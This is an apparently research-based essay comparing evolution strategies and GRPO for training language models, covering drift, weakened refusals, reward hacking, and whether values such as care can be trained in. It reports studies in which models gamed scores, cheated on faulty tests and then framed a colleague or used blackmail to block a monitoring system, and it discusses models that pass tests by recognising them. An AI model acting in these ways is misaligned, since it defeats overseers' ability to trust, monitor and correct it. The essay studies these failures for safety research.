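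A model can also change its behaviour without becoming less accurate. Hoy and colleagues measured this change as the KL divergence between the model before and after each stage of training. For example, if a model used to give one of two possible words a probability of 90 per cent and now gives each 50 per cent, its KL divergence from the earlier model is 0.51.

One measure of side effects is the average divergence on the three untrained tasks divided by the divergence on the trained task. A ratio of 0 means that training changed the model's behavior only on the trained task, and a ratio of 1 means that its behavior on the other tasks changed just as much on average. The ratio was 0.533 ± 0.407 for the evolution strategy and 0.228 ± 0.108 for GRPO (mean ± standard deviation across three runs). The evolution strategy's mean is more than twice as high, but three runs with that much variation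 cannot establish a difference.

In the median run of the evolution strategy, training on mathematics made the model's answers drift by 0.31 on chemistry and 0.08 on mathematics. With GRPO, both figures were about 0.01. Yet chemistry accuracy under the evolution strategy rose by five percentage points during the same stage, so large drift on an unscored task can be harmless or even helpful.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* reports a larger loss from training Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown alone. The researchers tested the model on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy came close to its maximum after about 200 generations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best value. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable when the model was trained with GRPO.

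The researchers blame the size and density of the evolution strategy's changes. GRPO changed about 95 per cent of parameters by less than a millionth, while the evolution strategy changed most parameters by more than that. Hoy and colleagues similarly found that about 88 per cent of GRPO's changes were smaller than one hundred-thousandth, compared with 2 to 4 per cent of the evolution strategy's.

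### Evidence that models keep their abilities

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found the same large movement with little forgetting. Its models ended 41 to 44 times as far from their starting points with the evolution strategy as with GRPO. For the three models trained on school mathematics, its results give the following average changes across five other tasks:

| Change in single-answer accuracy (percentage points) | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
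|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 |

None of these changes looks like catastrophic forgetting. The study also concludes that the evolution strategy preserves other abilities better than GRPO, which is true of Pass@32 but not of single answers.

The study attributes the earlier HellaSwag result to overfitting, since that model trained on only 200 puzzles. Overfitting may have contributed, but an experiment by Hoy and colleagues suggests that drift can also do damage by itself. They moved a model progressively further in the direction of the evolution strategy's update, and then in random directions. Accuracy on MMLU and IFEval declined in much the same way in both cases, although overfitting cannot explain the decline in random directions.

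When Qiu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model to give short answers, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.81 with an evolution strategy and 1.59 with GRPO at similar rewards, even though only GRPO penalized divergence. But they measured divergence on new questions similar to the training questions. Hoy and colleagues also found less divergence with an evolution strategy on Countdown itself after the first stage, 0.21 compared with GRPO's 0.38. An evolution strategy can therefore change a model less on the scored task and more elsewhere, so low divergence on short answers is weak evidence that the model still refuses what it used to refuse.

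### Why distance is a poor guide to conduct

The distance of 87 is much larger than GRPO's 1.00, but it combines the movements of four billion parameters, each of about 0.0014. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, the evolved models moved by 2 to 4 per cent of the length of the original parameter vector, and the GRPO models by 0.05 to 0.1 per cent.

Random changes also tend to cancel out. Suppose an artificial neuron adds up 2,560 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by its own parameter. If every parameter moves up or down at random by 0.0014, the sum typically changes by about 0.07. If changes of the same size all push the sum in one direction, it changes by about 3.6. Gradient steps combine small changes in this way, so GRPO can teach a model to solve Countdown while moving its parameters a distance of only 1.00.

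Hoy and colleagues tested whether the two methods had found separate solutions by mixing the parameters of the two trained models in different proportions. The mixtures performed about as well as the two originals, and sometimes better. If the solutions were separate, a half-and-half mixture would have performed worse than either model. Most of the distance between the models' parameters therefore doesn't affect performance on the trained tasks, but it may affect behavior that those tasks don't test.

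We can also compare the accumulated drift with the noise in a single offspring. In these experiments, the step size α is half the noise scale σ, so the drift in any one direction has a typical size of

½ × √(T/N) × σ

With 30 offspring per generation, the parent's random drift is 0.9σ after 100 generations, slightly less than the noise one offspring receives at the start. Dailey and colleagues found that noise of about this size left an untrained model's average score roughly unchanged, so it is not surprising that models remain usable. But the drift reaches 1.8σ after 400 generations and 5σ after 3,000. Short experiments are therefore weak evidence about the long or repeated training that a frontier model might undergo.

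Dispositions that developers trained deliberately may be more vulnerable to drift. If refusal training leaves a model near a peak, as Sudoku training did in the experiments by Dailey and colleagues, drift will tend to weaken its refusals. Near a smooth peak, the average decline is proportional to the squared distance from the peak, which grows in proportion to the number of generations. The fairly steady decline on MMLU fits this pattern, though four measurements are too few to confirm it.

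### More offspring, smaller steps or fewer generations

The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of offspring per generation, so halving it takes four times as many offspring. Hoy and colleagues would have needed about 226,000 offspring per generation, instead of 30, to reduce it to GRPO's 1.00 after 100 generations. If each offspring attempted 200 problems, that would be about 45 million answers per generation.

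Smaller steps have the same effect at the same cost. When the score is linear near the parent, each generation moves the model uphill by α on average, so a total uphill movement of P takes T = P/α generations. Substituting α = P/T into the random-walk formula gives

expected squared distance = P²d/(NT)

NT is the total number of offspring scored in the run. Halving the drift without reducing progress therefore takes four times as many scored offspring, whether the developer uses larger generations or more generations with smaller steps. Using larger generations is faster if there are enough GPUs to run the offspring in parallel.

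Stopping earlier also reduces drift and saves computation. If the HellaSwag experiment had stopped at 200 generations instead of 500, the model would have moved 37 per cent less and lost very little Countdown accuracy. Hoy and colleagues limited each task to 100 generations in their four-task runs because training for 300 generations did serious damage to earlier skills. But progress doesn't always level off that early. When they trained on chemistry alone, stopping at 100 generations instead of 300 lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points.

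### Penalties and anchors

A developer can subtract from each offspring's score a penalty for its KL divergence from the original model. The penalty discourages changes in behaviour, which matter more than distance in parameter space. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues, which found that forgetting in gradient training correlates strongly with this divergence.

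The penalty requires the original model to also process every answer, which roughly doubles the arithmetic of an evolution strategy. The penalty also protects behaviour only on the prompts the developer uses to measure divergence, so measuring divergence on Countdown puzzles would do little to protect how the model talks with grieving people.

The penalty also starts out weak. Close to the original model, KL divergence grows with the square of the displacement, so at the start, adding some noise and subtracting the same noise increase it equally, and the penalty does not push the model in either direction. Once the model has drifted, noise that carries it further away incurs a larger penalty than noise that brings it back. The penalty then pulls the model back, more strongly the further it has drifted.

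Anchoring pulls the parameters towards their original values. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) describes one version for gradient training, called L2-init, which penalises the squared change in each parameter. An evolution strategy doesn't need to search for the effect of this penalty, because the direction back to the original values is already known. The developer could move every parameter 1 per cent of the way back after each generation. This takes almost no computation, but the developer has to keep a copy of the original parameters.

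With the settings of Hoy and colleagues, this anchor would keep random drift within a distance of about 62, but it would also limit useful changes. In the linear model, the parent could never get further uphill than about 100 ordinary generations would take it, and it would need about 400 generations to get nearly that far. Without the anchor, 400 generations with steps a quarter of the usual size would make the same progress with a drift of only 43. Anchoring is therefore better as a safeguard against running too long than as a replacement for smaller steps.

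Elastic weight consolidation is an anchor that holds important parameters more tightly than others. It estimates importance from examples of the behaviour to be preserved, normally using gradients. *MSSR* (2026) points out that this requires reliable estimates for billions of parameters, and favours replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the new training. For an evolution strategy, replay would mean including harmful requests or conversations with distressed people in each offspring's test. How the model responds to them would then affect the score, so those dispositions would no longer drift freely. But each offspring would have to write more answers, someone would have to judge them, and dispositions that nobody thought to test would still be unprotected.

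### Searching fewer directions

Reducing d, the number of directions searched, can shrink the random walk much more than these other remedies. Gu and colleagues prove that irrelevant movement accumulates over repeated updates, but they search only 960 numbers. ESSA searches about 1,800. With the same step size and number of offspring, reducing d from four billion to 1,800 would reduce the distance by a factor of about 1,500.

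The behaviour might not become 1,500 times more stable, because each of those few numbers controls a coordinated change to many parameters. A small random change in one of them could affect behaviour more than a much larger change spread over billions of parameters. Both methods also use gradients to find their directions, so they lose part of the appeal of a purely evolutionary approach. Directions learned from mathematics could still change the model's refusals.

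Ideally, the search would not change the parts of the model that its other values depend on. *SafeEvo* (2026) did the reverse, using gradients. It located "refusal circuits", parts of a model that can produce refusals by themselves, and confined safety training to them. Across three models and two training methods, the models kept 99.58 per cent of their original abilities on average, and their harmfulness scores were 63 per cent lower than with ordinary safety training. A developer might instead freeze the refusal circuits while an evolution strategy improves mathematics elsewhere in the model. This might not be enough, because changes elsewhere could alter the signals that reach the frozen circuits. It would also be hard to locate a circuit for a disposition as broad as care.

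### What noise does to refusals

No published study appears to have tested refusals, honesty or harmlessness after training a model with an evolution strategy on an unrelated task. Korotyshova and colleagues used ESSA with a reward model for helpful and harmless replies, but their score included harmlessness.

The closest evidence comes from adding random noise to a model without training it further. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. They measured how often it complied with such requests, using two classifier models and a simple check for standard refusal phrases.

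| Noise in the parameters | General accuracy (%) | Harmful compliance, HarmBench classifier (%) | Harmful compliance, Llama Guard (%) | No refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| Weak | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Medium | 62.3 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Strong | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |

Even weak noise made the model more compliant, by about three or four percentage points. General accuracy fell by 2.9 points, close to the 3.7-point loss on MMLU that Hoy and colleagues found after 400 generations. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but it suggests that drift of that size could noticeably weaken refusals. The measures give different estimates of how much harm stronger noise does. The check for refusal phrases may overestimate it, because it counts confused replies as compliance if they contain no refusal.

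Liu and colleagues then tried to make refusals more robust with a method close to evolution strategies. After 100 steps of gradient-based safety training, they made ten updates by comparing pairs of models with opposite noise, scoring each model by its loss on safety examples. When they rounded the model's parameters to four bits, the HarmBench classifier found harmful compliance in 6.7 per cent of cases, compared with 9.0 per cent without the extra updates. Under strong random noise, however, compliance was 12.0 per cent with or without the extra updates. A version that updated only the most sensitive layers lowered it to 10.7 per cent, but compliance rose slightly when measured by the check for refusal phrases. Evolutionary search can therefore help protect refusals when they are part of the score, but its benefit against random noise, the disturbance most like drift, is uncertain.

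### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could take a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, then train ten copies on school mathematics with an evolution strategy and ten with GRPO, stopping them all at the same accuracy. Ten more copies would receive only random noise of the same size as the evolution strategy's drift.

The researchers would then give every copy the same tests. These should include harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, since a model that refused everything would otherwise look safe. To test honesty, the researchers could use questions the original model answers correctly and have the user insist on a wrong answer. They could also include messages from people in distress and requests that would benefit the user at someone else's expense. Detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 10 to 13 per cent would take roughly 1,800 requests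 per method, and more if results varied a lot between copies.

The untrained copies would help identify the cause. If they lost their refusals as often as the evolved copies, drift would be the likely explanation, and more offspring or smaller steps should help. If the evolved copies lost theirs more often, the mathematics training would probably have changed how they treat people, and reducing the random movement would not be enough. To test care, the researchers could first train the model to be considerate, then repeat the experiment and check whether it stayed considerate after learning mathematics.

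## How precisely each method can aim at a chosen value

Gradient training gives developers more ways to specify a value than an evolution strategy does. An evolution strategy learns only from the scores of its offspring. Gradient training can learn from scores, example replies, people's choices between two replies, and documents about how a model should behave. But experiments published in 2026 show that a model can learn to describe a value, or to act on it in familiar situations, and still fail to act on it elsewhere.

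### What each method can learn from

Suppose a developer wants a model to weigh harm to people outside the conversation. A user asks for the quickest way to clear snow from his drive. The quickest way is to push it onto the pavement, but that would block a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. A considerate reply would suggest piling the snow on the lawn and explain why.

With gradient training, the developer can write that reply as a demonstration, and supervised fine-tuning makes each of its words more likely. A 100-word reply gives the model about 100 separate targets, including the word "lawn".

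The developer can also ask people to choose between the lawn reply and the pavement reply. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain, a reward model usually learns from such pairs through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

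If the reward model gives the lawn reply a 2 and the pavement reply a 1, it predicts that 73 per cent of people would prefer the lawn reply. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices. The developer can instead write a principle and use another model to evaluate replies against it.

Before the model learns to act as an assistant, alignment midtraining continues its pretraining on articles, stories and other documents about AI systems that behave as the developer intends. These documents can explain why the pavement matters and when an exception would be reasonable.

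An evolution strategy could use all of this material, but only after converting it into a fitness score. The score could be the probability that an offspring assigns to the lawn reply, or the number of its replies that follow the written principle. Either way, the search receives one number per offspring. If each offspring has 200 conversations and passes or fails each one, there are 201 possible scores, so each score carries less than 8 bits of information. With thirty offspring and 300 generations, the search receives at most 8.6 kilobytes of information about the chosen value, or roughly four pages of text.

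GRPO's scores contain no more information than those used in evolutionary search, since 40,000 pass-or-fail marks hold at most 5 kilobytes. Text can provide much more. One midtraining experiment used 190 million tokens of documents, although most of the documents repeated the same few ideas in different forms.

### Where the intention can get lost

To train concern for outsiders with an evolution strategy, the developer first has to choose test conversations. If they all involve neighbours, the model may learn to consider neighbours but not people who live downstream of a factory. Then a judge has to score the replies. If the judge gives a point to any reply that shows concern for others, a reply that recommends pushing snow onto the pavement and adds "but do be considerate to your neighbours" might earn the point.

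Adding up the points also discards information about which conversations an offspring failed. Suppose one offspring protects outsiders in 150 conversations and ignores them in the 50 where protecting them would annoy the user. Another also fails in 50 conversations, but those have nothing in common. Both score 150, so the search treats them alike, although the first fails when concern for outsiders conflicts with pleasing the user. The update can also change dispositions that no test conversation covers, through off-task drift.

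Gradient training misses the intended value in other ways. Documents may teach the model to talk about outsiders without changing the advice it gives. Demonstrations may fit more than one motive. If the considerate reply also pleases the user in every demonstration, a model disposed only to please users would write the same replies. Reinforcement learning then relies on a judge with the same weaknesses described earlier.

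GRPO keeps the scores for different conversations separate, so it can correct the model in the 50 difficult conversations even if the model does well in the other 150. But at least one answer to a difficult prompt has to be considerate, or GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

### Evolution's record of literal answers

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way its designer did not intend, and evolutionary search did this long before language models existed. In their collection of anecdotes from digital evolution, Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk or crawl. He scored them on speed, and some evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over instead of walking or crawling. In another case, researchers used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in its output were in order. The evolved program passed by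 returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

These cases involved small programs and simulated bodies. Lehman and colleagues collected them because they were surprising, so they don't show how often evolution hacks a score, but they do show that it can. An evolution strategy working on a large language model might still be less prone to this, as Qiu and colleagues argue.

Their evidence is the experiment in which they trained a model to give short answers. For each question they had a shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", and the reward depended only on length:

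reward = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsensical symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. The evolution strategy had no penalty, and none of its runs hacked the reward.

The formula gives both "Red" and "###" the maximum reward of zero, so the hack could not score higher than a correct answer. The experiment shows which of these two equally rewarded kinds of answer each method reached, and the evolution strategy reached the better one. It doesn't show whether an evolution strategy would resist a hack that scored higher than honest work, as the empty list did. The evidence also comes from one model and one task, with four runs for each setting.

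### Is a population harder to fool?

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, GRPO samples its words at random, so it may produce a nonsense symbol that earns a high reward, and training then makes that symbol more likely. The offspring in their evolution strategy don't sample, so they never produce a rare symbol by chance. Second, an evolution strategy raises the average score of many noisy copies of the model. A hack that needs very precise parameters would fail in most of those copies, which would lower the average.

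The second reason applies only to fragile hacks. Suppose honest answers score 80 in every noisy copy, while a hack scores 100 in copies where it works and 40 in copies where the noise breaks it. If the hack works in a fraction p of the copies, its average score is 40 + 60p. The population average therefore favours the hack over honest answers if it is robust enough to work in more than two thirds of the copies.

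Many ways of faking concern, such as agreeing with the user or adding a kind phrase, are simple habits that small parameter changes probably won't disturb. Advising the user to put the snow on the lawn instead of the pavement takes several steps, because the model has to notice the pavement, consider who uses it and change its advice. If noise disrupts those steps more often than it disrupts the kind phrase, averaging over a population would favour faked concern.

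Dailey and colleagues found that the noise is also mild enough to leave an untrained model's average score roughly unchanged, so most of what a pretrained model can do survives it, including unwanted behaviors. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence for their account of how noise smooths the reward. They could test it with little compute by adding an evolution strategy's noise to the parameters of the GRPO models that wrote nonsense. If the noisy copies still wrote nonsense and scored well, population averaging would not explain why the evolution strategy avoided the hack.

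### What evolution does with a learned judge

The length reward was a fixed formula. A value such as concern for others would need a learned judge, and Korotyshova and colleagues tested ESSA, which searches a few thousand numbers inside a LoRA adapter, with two of them. In one experiment, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the replies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. Both ESSA and GRPO with LoRA raised the reward, but they changed the replies in different ways:

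| Measure | Before | ESSA | LoRA-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 626 | 745 | 722 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
| Uncertainty about the next word | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |

Replies became 19 per cent longer with ESSA and 15 per cent longer with GRPO. Longer replies may be more helpful, but Wang and colleagues list excessive length among the most common ways of exploiting a reward model. There was no sign that ESSA, the population search, avoided this problem. However, the predictability of the model's wording stayed much closer to that of the starting model with ESSA than with GRPO, which suggests a gentler change overall.

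In the other experiment, on helpful and harmless replies, ESSA earned a higher reward than GRPO but did no better when GPT-4o compared their replies. The extra reward may have reflected an improvement too small for GPT-4o to detect, or ESSA may have found features that the reward model overvalued, which would be mild reward hacking. The published comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, but it does not support the claim that evolution is better at using a learned reward model to find what people want.

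ESSA also aimed partly through gradient training on text, not just by score, because it started from a model that had already learned from demonstrations. Korotyshova and colleagues tried swapping the demonstrations between two tasks. A model trained on demonstrations of instruction following did nearly as well on HelpSteer2 as one trained on HelpSteer2 itself. A model trained on HelpSteer2 fell further behind on instruction following, since models do not learn to follow strict formats from HelpSteer2. Starting with no demonstrations gave the worst results on both tasks.

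### When passing the test decides who survives

Selection can also favour individuals that behave differently during a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with Avida, a system of self-copying programs. He wanted to prevent mutations that made the programs copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

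The programs' copying rate rose anyway, because Ofria had always used the same inputs in his test, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Giving the test the same random inputs as the normal environment helped, but some programs then evolved to use their faster copying method only at random. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then copy themselves faster. Although the programs could not intend to deceive, both behaviors spread because the test removed only the programs it caught.

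*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies a similar process in an abstract simulation. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a score on an alignment test and a number for how much good it does in the world. A belief that scores well on the test but does harm counts as deceptive. The program copies models with higher test scores more often.

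Let ρ be the correlation between a belief's score and its real value. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

When ρ is 0, this is a quarter, because half of the beliefs score well and half of those do harm. When ρ is 0.8, it is still about a tenth. In the simplest version of the simulation, selection raised the average deceptive share to about 35 per cent with ρ = 0, while the share was zero with ρ = 1. The models' final test scores were almost the same in every case, around 0.4, so a developer could not have told from the scores alone whether the test measured anything worthwhile. Selecting more aggressively made the population settle sooner but barely changed the outcome.

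In another version, Eicher drew 10 per cent of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and the final deceptive share was 32 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the final share also includes harmful, well-scoring beliefs from a neutral cluster whose average value was barely above zero. Some of the apparent increase was therefore there from the start. The rise from 25 to 35 per cent is more reliable evidence because both figures cover the same kind of belief.

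In the fuller versions of the simulation, beliefs could mutate and the tests could change. Deception fell significantly without lowering test scores only when Eicher combined mutation with better evaluators and tests that adapted to the population. The simulated beliefs are random points, so we can't infer anything about real language models from the percentages. But the simulation does show that repeated selection needs a better test than a single check does, because harmful traits that pass once are copied along with the good ones.

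### Teaching a value through documents

Documents could be used to teach a model which motive lies behind the conduct it sees in demonstrations, which scores cannot do. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different specifications of how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models came to hold different values depending on the specification. The method also substantially reduced harmful behaviour in tests where models acted on their own.

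Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this effect is. They invented a world in which a model assigns trading runs to crews. A model motivated by profit should hire the cheapest crew, while one motivated by a charter should give priority to the qualified crews with the fewest runs that year. The crew favoured by the charter cost about 1.5 times as much on average. After midtraining on documents about one motive, each model learned from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

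When the motives later conflicted, the outcome depended mostly on which documents the model had read. A model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter 90 per cent of the time after reading about the charter, and maximised profit 92 per cent of the time after reading about profit. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, changed to favour the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and profit-maximising fell from 92 to 46 per cent.

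In ordinary chat, the model that now mostly chose profit still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that obeyed it. This is worrying for a value like concern for outsiders. In a large set of demonstrations, 2 per cent could easily show the assistant helping a user at someone else's expense, and a developer who asked the model about its values might notice nothing wrong.

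The researchers also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the demonstrations. After reading documents about the charter, the largest model followed those two clauses in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had read unrelated documents. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank further when the documents only described the clauses, without giving examples of models following them. The documents therefore helped the model apply a rule it had never practised, but not reliably.

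Reinforcement learning weakened the effect again. In a model with 26 billion parameters, charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after GRPO, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. Both motives led to the same choices during training, so the reward did not favour profit. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting phrases from it, but chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a deliberately simple world, and they expect that AI companies have better methods than the public ones they used.

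OpenAI has reported similar difficulties. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on about 340 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave well, a second on documents in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, without any safety training. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported that training on them shifts a model's behaviour toward the behaviour they depict.

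On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst, as expected. In conversations, the two copies that had read documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted on their own, their average results did not differ significantly. In one conversation test, on situations that require sustained concern for human well-being, which is close to care, the copy that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. OpenAI has no good explanation for this, but suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made the model more alert to questions of right conduct. It concludes that the documents about good behaviour did not meaningfully improve the model's alignment.

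To measure what training documents contribute, researchers need a value that no other stage of training already teaches. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals for this reason and wrote a 26-question test of how models reason about it. Animals also never use the model, so the test measures regard for beings outside the conversation more directly than most tests of helpfulness do.

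### How reward hacking spreads

A model that learns to exploit one score may also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced it in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 103 programming problems whose tests contained errors, so that correct programs failed. The model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Trained with GRPO, it learned to cheat almost every time. It then became more likely to misbehave elsewhere, for example by framing a colleague for a violation or using blackmail to block a new monitoring system.

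Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these problems prevented most of this. The model still learned to cheat, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny then tried to achieve the same effect with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. After the model learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 in different runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36), even though it had seemed to adopt the documents' view and defended it when challenged.

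Other documents did shape what the model learned later. After reading that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, the model reasoned that way more often once it had learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. If so, documents might easily link concern for outsiders to a new character but be less able to break a strong habit of pleasing the user. The study used one model and one set of problems, and more text might work better.

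Good conduct can also spread. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes rewarding a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model's behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement persisted when people or programs tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is the best evidence here that developers can aim at a broad value with gradients, though the aim depended mostly on the choice of scenarios and scores. An evolution strategy could use the same ones, but nobody appears to have tried this or tested whether reward hacking spreads in the same way when evolution produces it.

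### Care and its imitation

Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to compression, in which a score reduces the many aspects of people's values, such as honesty, tact and safety, to a single number. Very different replies can then earn the same score, as "Red" and "###" did. A better judge can tell some of these replies apart, for example by checking whether the advice keeps the pavement clear instead of whether it mentions the neighbours.

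A judge who sees only replies cannot tell apart two models that give the same replies, even if the judge is wise and has unlimited time. Suppose one model is disposed to protect outsiders and another to write whatever earns approval. If they give the same replies in every scored conversation, any score based on those replies will be identical. In an evolution strategy, the two models would have the same z-score and the same influence on the next parent. In GRPO, their answers would have the same advantage.

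Something other than the score then determines which disposition the model acquires. In gradient training, documents can lead the model to the intended motive, as they did for the charter, but a few conflicting examples can undo this. In an evolution strategy, the outcome depends on which disposition is more common among the variants near the parent and which survives noise better. The developer has no direct control over either.

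A developer can look for conversations in which the two dispositions would lead to different replies. For example, the user might be delighted with advice that harms someone who has no way to complain, and the model might have reason to think nobody will check. Adding such conversations to the score would penalise an imitator that failed them, but it would also reward a model that learned to recognise them as tests, much as Ofria's programs recognised his inputs.

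A developer could keep some conversations out of training and use them only to check the finished model. The check could then expose a model that only imitates the chosen value, even if training had missed this. But if the developer discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes, the check also becomes a fitness test, and the model that passes may only be the one that imitates the value best.

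A score could also measure what happens inside the model, which might differ even when the replies are the same. Qiu and colleagues propose using an evolution strategy to train on internal properties such as a model's confidence. The method can use such measures even if they have no derivative. To train for care this way, researchers would first have to find an internal property that distinguishes concern for the neighbour from a tendency to seek approval, and then check that training had not taught the model to fake that property too.

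## When selection produces care for others

Natural selection produced animal parents that feed and defend their young, without anyone scoring them for it. It is therefore the main precedent for breeding a model that cares about others. But selection favors help that reduces the helper's own chances of surviving or reproducing only under certain conditions. Biologists can describe some of these conditions precisely enough to test them on simulated animals and robots.

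### When costly help spreads

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* defines cooperation as help that benefits both the helper and the recipient, and altruism as help that benefits the recipient but leaves the helper worse off. Altruism is harder to explain, because an animal that gives up some of its own offspring to help others should leave fewer descendants to inherit its generosity.

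In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when altruism can spread anyway. His rule is

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Suppose a bird gives up one chick to help its brother raise three extra chicks. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, and the tendency to help spreads. If the bird helps a cousin instead, r is 0.125 and rb is only about 0.38, so the tendency dies out. This is because the brother is much more likely than the cousin to carry the same genes for helping.

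*The inclusive fitness controversy* explains that the most general version of this rule counts any statistical link between helpers and recipients as relatedness, even without family ties. For example, a "greenbeard" gene would give its carriers a visible mark and make them help others with the same mark. Two copies of one AI model would count as close relatives in this sense, but a model and a human would not. Because the general version applies to every case of natural selection, biologists disagree about how much it explains.

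Unrelated animals can also help each other if helpers get help in return. Hendrycks (2023) describes two forms of this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In direct reciprocity, the recipient later returns the help. In indirect reciprocity, helping earns a good reputation, and other individuals reward it. If a favour takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 4 to the recipient, doing it benefits the helper on average as long as the chance of getting one back is greater than a quarter.

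Partner choice also favors generosity, because animals that can choose their companions leave the stingy ones, and generous animals end up with better partners. Customers who switch chatbots put similar pressure on developers. But reciprocity and partner choice reward helping only those who can repay it, praise it or leave, which a newborn cannot do.

The way a population divides into groups matters too. Suppose there are two groups of ten animals, one with eight helpers and the other with two. Each helper raises the number of offspring that everyone in its group has, but has one fewer than its selfish neighbours. The numbers here are invented:

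| | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Share of helpers before | Share of helpers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with eight helpers | 5 | 6 | 80% | 77% |
| Group with two helpers | 2 | 3 | 20% | 14% |
| Both groups together | | | 50% | 55% |

The helpers' share falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more helpers grows faster. The gain lasts only if the animals regularly form new groups in which helpers again end up mostly with other helpers. Otherwise, the selfish minority gradually takes over even in that group.

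### Robots that gave their food away

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots. Eight small robots searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A neural network with 33 adjustable connections controlled each robot's wheels and determined whether the robot kept the reward for each item or gave it away. If the robot kept the reward, it earned c points. If it gave the reward away, the other seven robots split b points equally. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their connections to the next generation, with some mixing and mutation.

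The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. In a group of six clones and two unrelated robots, the chance that two randomly chosen robots are clones is about 0.54. Suppose an item is worth 1 point to a robot that keeps it and 4 points in total to the others if it is shared. Each time a robot shares, its genome loses 1 point and gains 2.1 points on average through its clones. In a group of unrelated robots, the genome still loses the point but gains nothing back.

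Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b). For each of the 25 combinations, they ran 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. Sharing became common in every combination where r was greater than c/b, and rare where r was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average rate of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, though individual populations drifted up or down by chance.

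The robots had no memory and could not recognise their clones, so neither reciprocity nor favouritism can explain the result. The rule held even though many mutations had large effects and some changed both how well a robot foraged and how much it shared. Biologists had doubted that such a simple rule would work under those conditions.

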